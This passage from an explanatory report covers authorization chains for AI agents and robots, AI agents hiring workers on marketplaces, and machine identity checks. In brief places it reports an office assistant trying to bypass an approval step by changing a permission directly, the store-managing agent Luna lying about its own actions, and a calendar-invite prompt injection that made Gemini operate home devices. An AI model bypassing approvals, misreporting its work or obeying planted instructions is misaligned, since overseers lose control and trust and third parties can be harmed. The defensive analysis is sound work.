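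AIP does not protect against someone who misuses powers they legitimately hold, and it only partly protects against someone who copies a token and reuses it before it expires. Prakash mainly addresses token reuse and withdrawn authority by keeping tokens valid for less than an hour. This suits an agent doing online research, but the letting company orders on Monday for work on Thursday, so someone would have to issue a fresh token on Thursday morning. If they checked the current mandate first, they would notice that the trench had moved.

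### The Human Delegation Provenance protocol

Dalugoda's Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP) records which human authorised a task and which agents handled it. A signed token contains the human's identity, a statement of intent and the permitted number of steps. Each agent that passes on the task appends an entry with its identity, the time and a summary of what it did. The signature on each entry covers the original signature and every earlier entry, so changing or removing an entry invalidates all the signatures from that point on.

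The recipient checks the token's version, expiry and original signature, then the numbering of its entries, their signatures, the number of steps, and finally the session for which the issuer made the token. The recipient needs only the issuer's public key, the session's identifier and the current time, so it can do this offline.

In HDP, the original scope stays fixed as authority is passed on, and later entries describe actions without narrowing that scope. Dalugoda states that HDP records the scope and leaves enforcement to other software. If an excavator dug 8 m under an HDP token that allowed 6 m, the token would still verify. An agent fooled by a malicious message could also add a genuine entry with a misleading summary, and HDP could not detect this.

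Version 0.1 uses the issuer's key for every signature, which is a more awkward limitation for work between companies. The contractor could add an entry only if the letting company signed it or shared its private key, and with that key the contractor could also write itself a new mandate. Dalugoda plans separate keys for version 0.2. Two people can already authorise a task jointly by issuing linked tokens, each with its own signature. This would suit building sites well. For example, the letting company and the park operator could record that both had agreed to the same trench.

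| Design | Shows the whole chain? | Narrows offline? | Crosses company boundaries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth with Token Exchange | Partly: the server can list successive actors | No | Only where the companies have linked their systems |
| Macaroons | Shows the conditions, but not who added them | Yes | Poorly, since every verifier needs the secret key |
| AIP, using Biscuit | Yes, with signatures | Yes | Yes, if the verifier trusts the published keys |
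| HDP, version 0.1 | Yes, for recorded steps | No | Others can check the token but cannot safely extend it |

### The state of the drafts

Several engineers want to add offline narrowing to OAuth through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, so a draft's appearance on the IETF's website doesn't mean the IETF has approved it. A draft lapses after six months unless someone renews it.

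Niyikiza's Attenuating Authorization Tokens would let a holder derive a narrower token offline, including limits on the details of a request. The version of 15 June 2026 is an individual submission that expires on 17 December. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei draft that expires in January 2027, takes a similar approach. The server issues the first token, and each holder can sign another for the next party's key. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, proposed adding a record of the delegation chain to existing tokens, but that version expired in September.

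Asor (2026) intends *Agent Delegation Chain* to converge with Niyikiza's proposal, which may reduce the number of competing formats. Asor also names as a predecessor SDSI/SPKI, a certificate system that long predates AI agents. The basic method is therefore well known, and most of the remaining work is agreeing on one format and persuading people to use it.

The second part may take longer. Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, none of which had any authentication. OAuth has since become an option in the protocol. Dalugoda cites a 2025 index of 30 agent systems, only one of which signed its requests.

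### How €4,000 becomes €7,200

A chain check compares each grant with its parent, so it can miss a problem between two grants with the same parent. Suppose the letting company's agent, whose own limit is €4,000, sets two sub-agents to find a contractor quickly and gives each a limit of €3,600. Both grants are valid because each is below the agent's limit. If both sub-agents sign a contractor, the company owes up to €7,200. Together they also exceed the limit of one repair, although each has arranged only one.

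AIP does not prevent this. Prakash states that its budgets cap individual tokens and that the surrounding software has to enforce the total. One solution is to split the money in advance. Two sub-agents with limits of €2,000 each can't spend more than €4,000 together, even if they have no connection, but neither could accept a reasonable quote of €3,400.

The alternative is a central account that reserves money before anyone signs, as in Blackburn and colleagues' payment system. Once the first sub-agent has reserved €3,600, the second can commit no more than €400 unless the first finds no contractor and releases the money. The account has to handle requests one at a time. Zhou and Zhang note that the guarantees of Bounded Agents, a research system that tracks budgets over a whole session, rest on the same assumption. The account should reserve the one permitted repair in the same way.

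### The confused deputy

Most parties in a chain also have power that did not come through the chain. A confused deputy is a party that someone tricks into using its legitimate power on their behalf. For example, the contractor's booking software may be able to send machines anywhere through the contractor's account with the excavator firm. A tenant of Building D receives a notice about the drain repair and replies, "Please open the drain behind our building too." If the software treats this as an order, the excavator firm receives a genuine booking from a regular customer. The limits in the letting company's mandate don't prevent this, because the software used the contractor's account without presenting the mandate.

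An agent can bypass an approval process even when no one tricks it. An opinion piece in Biometric Update describes a test of an office assistant that could file requests for access to data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permission directly. If it had used a shared administrator account, the log would have shown the account's name but not who wanted the change.

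Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026) quotes a remedy from Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax. An agent that does a task for one person should have its own identity and attach that person's identity to every request. The agent can then do only what both it and the person are allowed to do. In the drain repair, the booking software would have to attach a customer's grant to each booking, and the booking for Building D would fail because no customer had granted permission for it.

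Thakker also warns about proxies, programs that keep passwords away from an agent and add them to its requests. This prevents the agent from leaking a password, but a proxy that adds one to any request is "a confused deputy waiting for instructions". He wants each agent to have its own identity at the proxy and a list of permitted destinations. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may influence a decision from information that may authorise one. The tenant's message is good evidence of a blocked drain, but it does not authorise anyone to dig.

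### NIST's ten tenets

On 27 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten principles for managing agent identity in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026). According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own accountable identity, separate from those of the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and humans should be involved when the stakes are higher. The system should keep an agent's permissions separate from its decisions about what to attempt, and record its actions in a tamper-evident log.

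To stop a confused deputy, NIST combines delegation, least privilege (no more access than the task needs), policy separation and deterministic access decisions, because no single tenet is enough. For the contractor's booking software, this would mean a grant for each customer and a fixed rule, outside the language model, that checks every booking against that customer's grant. The rule would still apply even if a persuasive message changed what the model attempted.

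NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. It began this work with a February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which drew more than 600 responses. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote the tenets, said standards are normally much more mature when NIST starts such a project. Most respondents wanted to develop existing standards further, while a smaller group wanted something new.

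The project's first results may also not cover hired contractors. *Shaping the future of AI security*, the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary of the February plans, says the project does not aim to manage access for outside agents from untrusted sources, though later stages may. To the letting company, the booking software of a contractor it found on Monday is such an agent.

### When the contractor wants a purchase order

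All of these designs work only if each party has compatible software. A small drainage firm may accept orders only by e-mail or phone. The verifiable chain then ends at the letting company's agent. The contractor's order to the excavator firm starts a new chain, and no signature connects it to the manager.

The agent can still write the mandate's limits into the purchase order as contract terms. These should include the location, dimensions and hours, a ban on changing them without written consent, and a duty to give any subcontractor the same terms. No software will reject an order for 8 m, so the 6 m limit then depends on the contractor keeping to the contract, though the letting company may have a claim against the contractor if it doesn't.

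The purchase order can also include the mandate's version number and a printed code that links to the signed text. The contractor only needs to forward the code. The attendant can scan it on site to verify the manager's signature and, with a connection, check the company's server to see whether the mandate is still current. This traces the authority back to the manager but does not prove that the contractor hired this particular excavator firm. To confirm that, the attendant has to call the contractor, preferably on a number obtained separately, since a forger would put a false one on the order.

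A phone order can carry less information. A common type of hash has 64 characters, which are hard to read aloud correctly at a noisy depot. The first eight have about 4.3 billion possible values, enough to reveal that two people are looking at different versions by mistake. A determined forger could still use a computer to try variants of a text until those eight characters matched. The contractor should therefore also repeat which side of the building the trench is on, its length and its depth. The agent should send a written confirmation and ask for a reply that restates these details, because a reply such as "Fine for Thursday" would not show which side the contractor plans to dig on.

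## Hiring people and firms through a marketplace

An agent that knows no suitable firm to receive its purchase order can search an online directory, as Luna did for its shop, or advertise on a marketplace such as RentAHuman, which opened for AI agents in February 2026. Suppose the excavator firm has no attendant free on Thursday, so its own AI agent advertises on RentAHuman for someone to stand beside the machine, keep people away from the trench and press the stop button if necessary.

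### From the posting to the payment

RentAHuman has a website for people, a programming interface for software and a server for the Model Context Protocol. According to Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp*, a copy of the company's own guide, an agent can open an account with only a name and an e-mail address, without a human operator. It can also request a short code, which its operator enters on the website to link the two. A hire then runs like this:

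1. The agent searches the profiles, or posts a task with a description, a price and the number of people it wants.
2. People apply. The agent can exchange messages with them before it accepts someone.
3. The hirer pays into escrow, which means that the platform holds the money until the work is finished. Some business accounts pay only afterwards.
4. The worker does the job and sends the proof that the posting asked for, such as a photo.
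5. The hirer approves the proof and releases the money, or opens a dispute, which freezes the money until an administrator decides.

If the hirer does neither, the money can go to the worker automatically. In the guide's example of a task for one chosen person, this happens two days after the deadline. The rule protects workers from an agent that stops responding, but it also means that workers can be paid for work nobody has reviewed.

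On its home page, RentAHuman asks hirers to confirm that the worker completed the task "exactly as requested". This check would not catch the mistake in the drain repair, because a photo of a trench on the east side matches Monday's order. An agent that compares the two would release the money.

An operator can intervene before the hire because a standard account has to pay through a checkout page. But an operator who pays there has approved the price, and not necessarily details such as which side of the building to work on. At GetterDone, a rival marketplace, the instructions for agents, as reproduced by Implexa, require the agent to repeat the price, scope, location and required proof to its user and wait for explicit approval before posting. A language model may still fail to follow these instructions, so a switch outside the model is more reliable. Sazabi, whose software connects agents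 to RentAHuman, lets users turn off the tools for posting and paying.

### Registered profiles and finished tasks

In December 2026, RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles of people who had signed up to be hired, but its home page gave no number of completed tasks. The evidence on actual hires suggests a far smaller business.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded all 303 public listings on 20 February, when the platform claimed 539,000 registered workers. The home page reported 12,049 "total bounties" that day, which equals the number of places for workers across those listings. A single listing can have hundreds of places. Only 37 listings were marked "completed", and 35 of these showed no place filled. The paper puts the number of filled places at 295, or 2.4% of the total, but one of its tables gives 0.8%.

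By the end of May, the number of public listings had more than tripled but was still tiny compared with the number of profiles. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman, and requesters had already cancelled 531 of them. In October, Pérez Colomé still described the platform's success as symbolic. Its founder, Alexander Liteplo, told him that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings and that the jobs are basic for now. An artist trying out the platform ordered one of these jobs, in which a person stood in a Budapest square for two hours, for $70, with a sign saying that an AI had hired them.

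The company also has more ambitious customers, according to *RentAHuman*, its entry at the start-up investor Y Combinator. The entry mentions data collection for robotics companies and an AI-managed laundromat, but doesn't give the number of tasks involved.

Nobody knows how many hires an agent arranged by itself. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 listings (32.7%) came through the interfaces for software, but a person can use those interfaces, and an agent can operate the ordinary website. In February, the platform's own label was "human" for 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through software, so it couldn't be used to identify agents. By May, some requesters had an agent or bot label, but these labels remain unverified.

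### What the postings ask of workers

Mehta and Deshkumar mainly wanted to know how much of this work was abusive. They each read all 303 listings independently and marked those relevant to security. Their agreement was high (κ = 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They found six categories of abuse: account fraud, impersonation, reconnaissance, social media manipulation, circumvention of login checks, and referral fraud. Each category has only 1 to 12 listings, and the sample covers only the platform's first two weeks.

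They also wrote seven simple filter rules, such as a search for suspicious keywords. The rules flagged 52 listings, 51 of which the two researchers had marked as security-relevant. This suggests that basic screening would have caught many such listings. But they wrote the rules after labelling the same listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones, especially once posters learned to avoid the keywords.

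Even a legitimate task can require workers to reveal a lot about themselves. YeckehZaare had two people code each listing for 13 requirements, with a third to settle disagreements. After removing advertisements and the like, 779 listings remained:

| Requirement | Share of the 779 listings |
|---|---|
| Action in the physical world | 48.5% |
| Photo | 37.1% |
| Proof of identity | 30.9% |
| Video | 26.6% |
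| Work, availability or evidence on several occasions | 19.4% |
| Proof of location | 10.7% |

Among listings labelled as coming from an agent or bot, 75.0% called for physical action, compared with 44.7% of those labelled human. YeckehZaare treats this difference as a hypothesis, because the 72 agent-labelled listings came from only 20 displayed names. The study also covers only what the listings requested, so it doesn't show what workers sent, whether they got paid, or whether the proof convinced anyone.

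### What each side can check

The excavator firm's agent and the person who answers its advertisement have never met, and each has reasons to doubt the other. RentAHuman answers some of their questions and leaves others to them:

| Question | What RentAHuman supplies | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the worker? | A profile, sometimes with an identity badge | Whether the same person turns up |
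| Can the worker do the job? | Listed skills and reviews | Whether earlier jobs resembled this one |
| Is the worker licensed and insured? | No tool for checking this in its guide for agents | Both |
| Did the worker attend? | Whatever proof the posting requires | Whether the proof shows this place on this day |
| Who is the principal? | A displayed name and an account identifier | The person or company behind the account |
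| Is the task lawful? | The poster's description | Its purpose, and any permit it needs |
| Has the site agreed? | No separate field in the listings | The site permission |
| Whom can the worker call? | Messages to the poster | A person with authority to stop the work |

Claims that the platform's workers are "verified" deserve some caution. In July, API Evangelist's *Rentahuman* described the platform as having more than 650,000 "verified humans", but the home page refers only to profiles and advises hirers to check each one's verification. Account holders who want an access key can also buy verification, which the instructions on Open Skill Index list as a subscription for $9.99 a month.

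Older marketplaces guarantee little more. Taskrabbit, where people hire others for household jobs, may check workers' identities and criminal records. But its terms, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *TaskRabbit Terms of Service*, state that a badge such as "vetted" does not guarantee that someone is skilled, licensed or insured, and that the company accepts no responsibility for the accuracy of the background checks. The terms for its delivery service add that Taskrabbit does not supervise or direct the work.

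The hirer therefore has to check the important points itself. The agent should confirm a licence or an insurance policy with its issuer, since a certificate can still look valid after the policy has lapsed. It should also ask whether the policy will cover excavation on the day of the job. These checks matter more for the contractor than for the attendant, because the contractor takes on the whole repair.

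Attendance is harder to prove. On Thursday morning the agent could send the attendant a new random number to write on paper and photograph in front of the excavator. This would rule out an old photo, but an edited one might still pass. A call to someone else on site would be better evidence. Neither method requires a copy of the attendant's passport.

The attendant has fewer ways to check the client. RentAHuman gives each agent a secret key and derives the account identifier from the matching public key, so a stranger can't easily take over that identity. But the same user can create several identities, and Mehta and Deshkumar found one account that had posted under three names. The key can show that two messages came from the same account, but not which company will pay.

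An AI agent has no legal identity, as JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out, so it may be unclear whether the other party to the contract is the agent's developer, the account owner or the platform. The posting can avoid this doubt by naming the excavator firm as the hirer and the letting company as the principal. It should also include the printed code for the signed mandate and a phone number for each company, so that the attendant can look up one of those numbers independently and call it before accepting the job.

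### Luna and Mona as employers

The Andon Labs experiments show what happens after an agent has found its workers. They involve few people, and much of the public information about them comes from the company or from interviews with its founders.

Luna had its credit card, a phone number, e-mail, internet access and a view through the security cameras to set up its shop. Blooloop, quoting Andon Labs, reports that gig workers built the shop and that Luna instructed its painters by phone. Luna could not do everything itself, and SFist reports that Andon Labs' founders signed the lease and helped with permits.

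Luna interviewed its two permanent employees without telling them at first that their only manager would be an AI. One of them, Felix Johnson, asked whether he would speak to a human during the interviews, and Luna said no. Workers who aren't told whether a human is involved may also not know who pays their wages. In this case, Andon Labs guarantees the pay and has promised to step in when needed.

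When Luna failed to schedule anyone for the opening day, it contacted its employees and persuaded one to give up part of a weekend and come in at the last minute. Other problems lasted longer. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes two customers' visit to the shop while Luna was offline. The employee there could not accept cash, a card or an online payment, because nobody had authorised them to. The customers then exchanged e-mails with Luna for about two weeks, and received contradictory instructions and payment links that failed, before they got their mugs, which were broken.

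In August, Luna dismissed an employee for repeated lateness. OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) calls this the first known dismissal by an AI manager. According to The Next Web, Luna first needed a reminder of its own rules. An agent can therefore lose track even of an instruction it wrote, so a worker can't rely on it to have the current version.

The cameras give Luna good evidence of attendance, but they also leave employees with little privacy from their manager. The earlier OECD entry lists surveillance of employees as a privacy concern. It also records that Luna lied about what it had done in the shop, so employees could not always believe its account of its own actions.

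In Stockholm, Mona had a similarly broad assignment, which PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes as a lease, a budget and full operational authority. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, held phone interviews and made an offer without human help. Current agents thus appear able to recruit people. The problems at Luna's shop mostly arose after hiring, when workers needed consistent instructions or permission to act.

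### The attendant beside the excavator

A human at the end of the chain can be a safeguard. A worker on site can see a child climb over the fence, smell gas or notice that the ground is giving way, even if nobody mentioned these dangers in the instructions. A person can also refuse a job that seems illegal, and may be more willing than a machine to act on a vague feeling that something is wrong.

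But a worker who sees only part of a job may be unable to tell whether it is harmful. Pérez Colomé describes a listing in Porto that paid €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and recording a video. Someone did it. The task was probably harmless, but the listing gave no reason for it, so the worker had no way to know. Mehta and Deshkumar warn that a request can look innocent while serving a harmful plan, because workers see only the immediate instructions.

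A worker's refusal may not stop the job. In the February sample, the median listing attracted 29 applications, so an agent can easily replace someone who asks awkward questions. Workers have another reason to stay quiet, since they are paid for finishing the task.

Both arguments apply to the excavator. On Thursday at 08:00, the attendant's posting reads "supervise trench, Building B", so nothing looks wrong when the machine starts on the east side. The attendant could prevent an injury that morning but could not know that the manager had moved the trench or which side the park operator had approved. If the attendant also had the mandate's version number and the phone numbers of the letting company and the park operator, two calls before the engine started would reveal both problems.

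These calls help only if the attendant is allowed to act on the answers. The employee in Luna's shop could see that a customer wanted to pay but had no authority to take the money. An attendant without authority to keep the excavator switched off would have the same problem, and the result would be more dangerous. The attendant should therefore have authority to stop the machine without the agent's approval, especially when the agent is offline.

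The attendant also should not depend on the platform's e-mails for corrections, because RentAHuman sends each person at most one notification e-mail every four hours. If the agent writes at 15:00 on Wednesday to confirm the meeting point and at 17:05 to report the trench's new location, the second message may not trigger an e-mail, in which case the attendant would see it only by opening the account.

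The excavator firm can at least remove the attendant's financial reason to stay silent. When an agent offers a task to a chosen person on RentAHuman, it writes the completion criteria itself. For this job, it could count the task as complete if the trench is finished or if the attendant stopped the work and reported why, with the same fee in either case.

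## Checking that the robot is the one that was approved

An attendant may keep the excavator switched off, and one good reason to do so is that the wrong machine has arrived. The last grant in the drain repair's chain names one excavator, which the excavator firm calls X-17. On Thursday morning a trailer brings an excavator with "X-17" painted on its arm, but anyone could have painted that on a different excavator.

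### Four claims about one excavator

To accept the machine as the approved one, the attendant has to believe four claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| This machine is X-17 | A fresh answer, signed with a key inside the machine | The manufacturer |
| The excavator firm operates it | A current certificate or grant that names X-17's key | The excavator firm |
| It runs the approved software | Attestation, which is signed evidence of its hardware and software | The software's maker, and whoever approved that version |
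| It is fit for this job | A data sheet, an inspection record and a test before work | The inspector and the people on site |

Each claim can be false while the others are true. For example, X-17 is the right machine with the wrong operator if a thief drives it away, and an excavator with perfect software can still have a cracked hydraulic hose.

Most of the methods for proving these claims come from computer networks, where the devices are routers and servers. Applying them to a hired excavator is an extrapolation, and X-17 and its security chip are hypothetical.

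### A key that stays inside the machine

A painted number is easy to copy because everyone can see it. A private key inside a security chip is much harder to copy, because the chip uses the key to sign but never outputs it. The attendant's tablet can test for the key without learning it:

1. The tablet generates a new random number r and sends it to the excavator.
2. The chip calculates the signature s = Sign(k, r) with its private key k, and the excavator returns s with a certificate that contains the matching public key.
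3. The tablet checks the certificate, then uses the public key to verify s.
4. It compares the public key with the one in the last grant.

This exchange is called a challenge and response. A recording of yesterday's answer fails because it contains yesterday's number.

The exchange proves that X-17's chip answered, but the chip need not be in the machine on the trailer. A dishonest operator could bring another excavator and have its radio forward r to X-17 at the depot, which would return a valid signature. Forwarding adds a delay, but it may be too small to detect. If the depot is 15 km away, the 30 km round trip adds at least 100 microseconds, while a security chip may need many milliseconds to sign, and ordinary variations in that time can hide the delay. Special radios can measure distance more reliably. Without one, the attendant can plug the tablet into the service port and read the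 serial number on the frame, so that the operator would at least have to rebuild part of the machine to cheat.

### Certificates from the factory and the owner

The tablet still needs evidence that this public key belongs to X-17. Under IEEE 802.1AR, a standard for the identity of network devices, the manufacturer provides that evidence by giving each device an initial device identifier (IDevID) at the factory. The IDevID consists of a protected private key and a certificate, signed by the manufacturer, that binds the device's serial number to its public key. The certificate normally lasts for the device's whole life, and the tablet can check it offline using the manufacturer's public key.

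The manufacturer does not know the name "X-17", however, because the excavator firm chose it. The standard lets an owner add a locally significant device identifier (LDevID), with a certificate that could contain the firm's name and fleet number. The certificate shows that the firm enrolled the machine at some point. If the firm sells X-17 and nobody removes the certificate, the machine can still present it after the sale.

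The last grant in the chain is therefore better evidence of who operates the excavator now. The firm signed it for this job, it names X-17's key, and it expires on Thursday at 14:00. But it shows only that the firm assigned the machine, not who is at the remote controls.

### Attestation of the software

In the IETF's architecture for attestation, RATS (Remote ATtestation procedureS), X-17 is the attester, which produces evidence about itself. A verifier evaluates the evidence, and a relying party, such as the contractor, uses the result to decide what to do. The verifier depends on an endorser, usually a manufacturer, to vouch for the hardware that signs the evidence, and on a reference value provider to supply the hashes of acceptable software.

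Much of the evidence comes from the machine's start-up. In a common design, a small program in protected memory hashes the next program before starting it, that program hashes the one after it, and so on. The security chip combines the hashes in a register. If R₀ is the starting value, H a hash function and pᵢ the i-th program, the register changes as follows:

Rᵢ = H(Rᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(pᵢ))

The symbol ‖ means the two values are joined end to end. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so the final value depends on every program and their order. The chip signs that value together with a fresh random number, and the verifier compares the signed value with the reference values.

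RATS describes two routes for the result. In the background-check model, the contractor receives the evidence from X-17 and forwards it to the verifier. In the passport model, X-17 obtains a signed result from the verifier and shows it to whoever asks. The passport model suits a site without a signal, since X-17 can collect the result at the depot at 07:00, but that result won't reflect an update that someone installs at 07:30.

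Attestation also covers only what the machine measures. If the start-up process hashes the control program but not the neural network's weights, somebody can replace the network without changing the hash. A matching hash shows that the approved version started, but not that this version digs well or that no attacker has taken it over since.

### Fitness for the job

Someone has to compare the data sheet with the job, check that a competent person has inspected this particular machine, and try the controls before digging starts, because a hash can't show that a bucket is narrow enough or that the stop button works. An inspector can sign the record and include the machine's serial number so that the firm can't use one good report for its whole fleet.

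The excavator can also report its own condition, but signing a sensor reading doesn't make it true. Developers use the Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2) to build a robot's software from many small programs that exchange messages. Its security tools, called SROS2, protect those messages once they enter the communication system. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026), a study of attacks on robots, points out that SROS2 can't establish whether a message's content matches the robot's physical state. If a faulty sensor reports that the arm is a metre east of its actual position, SROS2 will protect and deliver that message like any other.

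### What SROS2 secures

That protection is still worth having. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that the messaging layer under ROS 2 lets any program join without authentication by default. If X-17 ran ROS 2 with that default, anyone who got onto its internal network could add a program that sends movement commands.

When SROS2 is switched on, each participant needs a certificate from an authority that all of them recognise. SROS2 can also restrict which message channels a program may use and encrypt the traffic. An intruder's program then couldn't join the network or alter a command on its way to the arm.

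These permissions cover programs and channels, not the letting company or its trench. Suppose X-17's planner is allowed to send digging paths to the arm. It receives Monday's order and sends a path on the east side. SROS2 confirms that the planner sent the path and that nobody changed it, but it has no information about who ordered the work or whether they still want it. A separate program would have to check the delegation chain before the planner receives the task.

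### Drone Remote ID

Public identification schemes let passers-by identify a machine without access to its internal network. The United States already has one for drones, called Remote ID. According to *Remote Identification for Drone Pilots*, from the US aviation regulator (the FAA), a drone with built-in Remote ID broadcasts a message from take-off to shutdown. The message contains an identifier, the drone's position and speed, its control station's position, the time and any emergency status. Most personal wireless devices can receive it, according to the website of Rupprecht Law, a law firm. By June 2024, the FAA had accepted more than 300 declarations that products comply with the scheme.

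The required message elements do not include a digital signature, so a phone can display a drone's serial number but cannot verify that the drone sent it. A small transmitter could broadcast a copied number. The IETF has specified a way to authenticate these broadcasts, but the US does not require it.

Owners of older drones can attach a broadcast module instead. The eCFR rule *Minimum message elements broadcast by remote identification broadcast modules* defines the drone's identity as the module's serial number. If the owner moves the module to another drone, the second drone broadcasts the same number.

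Under *PART 89—REMOTE IDENTIFICATION OF UNMANNED AIRCRAFT*, the pilot of a drone with built-in Remote ID must land as soon as practicable if the broadcast stops. A similar rule would suit excavators well. If its broadcast stopped, an excavator could finish its current movement, lower the bucket and wait. Even a perfect broadcast would show which machine it was and where its controls were, but not who had ordered the job.

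### China's robot codes

In May 2026, a standards committee under China's industry ministry launched a platform that gives each humanoid robot a 29-character code. According to Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026), the code has two characters for the country, four for the manufacturer, six for the model and 17 for the individual robot. More than 28,000 robots had codes at the time. The article says that people can scan a robot they meet on the street to see its maker, model and production date, but the Beijing government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) describes the robots' "ID cards" as still to come.

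Reports also disagree about how binding the scheme is. CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, reports a strict rule of "no code, no market access". Guangming Daily says that only group standards exist so far and that mandatory ones are being prepared. Group standards in China are voluntary, so CGTN seems to overstate what the law currently requires.

The ministry then published draft interim measures on robot identification codes on 6 November and invited comments until 5 December. *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码”*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, says the measures would extend the codes from humanoids to every type of robot. The measures rely on a national standard, GB/T 48541-2026, which was still a draft. Standards of this type are normally voluntary, but a regulation that cites one can make it binding in practice. On 2 December, the ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard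 for humanoids that would require a unique, tamper-proof identifier, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard barring humanoid robots*.

A code in a register is useful for recalls and accident investigations, but these accounts do not describe a secret key that the robot could use to prove the code is its own. Someone could photograph a printed code and stick a copy on another machine. The register might expose the copy if people reported seeing the same code in both Wuhan and Ningbo within an hour.

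The humanoid standard does cover what happens to a robot's identity when its parts change, which factory certificates leave open. 周 (2026) explains in *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, that a repairer who replaces a key part must have authorization, bind the code to the robot again and retest it. The same rule would make sense for X-17. If a mechanic moved its control unit, security chip included, into another excavator, that machine would pass the challenge and response as X-17.

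### The RaonSecure project

A South Korean project aims to link a robot's identity to what it is allowed to do. RaonSecure, a security company whose technology is used in the country's mobile identity cards, leads the project with support from the science ministry and a public IT agency. 이 reports in *라온시큐어, 피지컬AI 보안기술 정부 연구개발 과제 주관기관 선정*, for the news agency Newspim, that each robot and AI agent would receive its own digital ID, and one system would manage its permissions, delegations and activity records. When a robot operates equipment, the system would check the robot's identity and authority in real time and block commands outside the permitted range.

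Six partners are working on other parts of the project, including one-time access codes and trials with data from real factories. Biometric Update's *RaonSecure extends digital identity technology to robots and AI systems* notes that the project goes further than China's codes because it also controls permissions. As described, the project comes closest to what the drain repair needs.

It is still a plan. At a company event in September, a humanoid received a digital staff ID and then checked visitors' mobile IDs, according to 이, in *라온시큐어, '2026 시큐업' 개최…"에이전틱AI 보안 5대 솔루션 공개*. This shows that a robot can hold and read credentials, but it is harder to make one stop a moving arm because an order is outside somebody's authority. The first planned uses are in smart factories, where one company can often decide which identities to accept. The park, the contractor and the excavator firm would first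 have to agree on which ones to accept.

### X-22 arrives instead

At 06:40 on Thursday, X-17's hydraulic pump fails at the depot. The excavator firm instead sends X-22, a larger model that weighs 8.4 tonnes rather than 5.2, to Building B. Its arm is marked "X-22", and nobody is trying to deceive anyone.

| Check on site | Result for X-22 |
|---|---|
| Signatures, limits and dates in the delegation chain | Pass, because they do not depend on which machine is present |
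| Manufacturer's certificate, without comparing the number | Passes, because X-22 is a genuine machine |
| Excavator firm's certificate | Passes, because the firm owns both machines |
| Attestation against the maker's list of approved software | Passes if the list includes X-22's software |
| Challenge and response against the key in the last grant | Fails, because the grant names X-17's key |
| Comparison of weight with a limit | Fails only if somebody set a limit that X-22 exceeds |

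Only the last two checks can detect the substitution, and the excavator firm can make the challenge and response pass within a minute by signing a new last grant that names X-22's key. The firm has the authority to do this because the contractor's grant allows it to dig the trench and doesn't mention a machine. The attendant's tablet then shows a valid chain to an excavator that neither the letting company nor the park operator has considered.

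Naming X-17 in the mandate would prevent this. The firm would need a new approval to use a different excavator, and the request would go up the chain to a manager who probably can't tell the two machines apart. This is reasonable when the condition of the individual machine matters, for example if the insurance covers only X-17. For an ordinary repair, it mostly gives the manager another request to approve without reading.

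A mandate could name the model instead. A second excavator of the same model could then replace the first without a call, though it may have different software or a worn brake. X-22 would fail the check because it is a different model, even if it suited the job better.

The third option is to describe the required capability, such as a tracked excavator of at most 6 tonnes with a bucket no wider than 60 cm. This gives the firm the most freedom, but somebody has to choose the right properties to specify. Suppose X-17's tracks touch the ground over 1.5 m² and X-22's wider tracks over 2.4 m². Pressure is weight divided by area, so both machines exert about 34 kilopascals on the ground. X-22 would then meet a limit on ground pressure but exceed a limit on total weight. If there is an old cellar under the car park, whether its roof holds may well depend on the total weight.

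For the drain repair, the mandate should probably set capability limits, and the excavator firm's last grant should name the individual machine. The firm could then replace X-17 with a similar excavator by signing a new grant and informing the contractor and the attendant. X-22 would need new approval because it exceeds 6 tonnes. The park operator may still insist on a particular machine, since the park's ground has to carry the weight.

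### Hijacked accounts and software updates

An attacker may be able to use the approved robot instead of a fake one. Someone who steals the password to the excavator firm's booking account can send the real X-17 to dig behind Building D. The machine, operator and software would all match the approval, and X-17 may be fit for digging there.

Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, argues that attacks on physical systems increasingly abuse legitimate access in this way. He works for Okta, which sells identity software, but one of his examples supports the point. In 2025, researchers hid instructions in a Google Calendar invitation and got the AI assistant Gemini to operate lights, shutters and a boiler in a smart home, making it a confused deputy. For both X-17 and the contractor's booking software, the remedy is to require a customer's grant with every booking, because a stolen password does not provide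 one.

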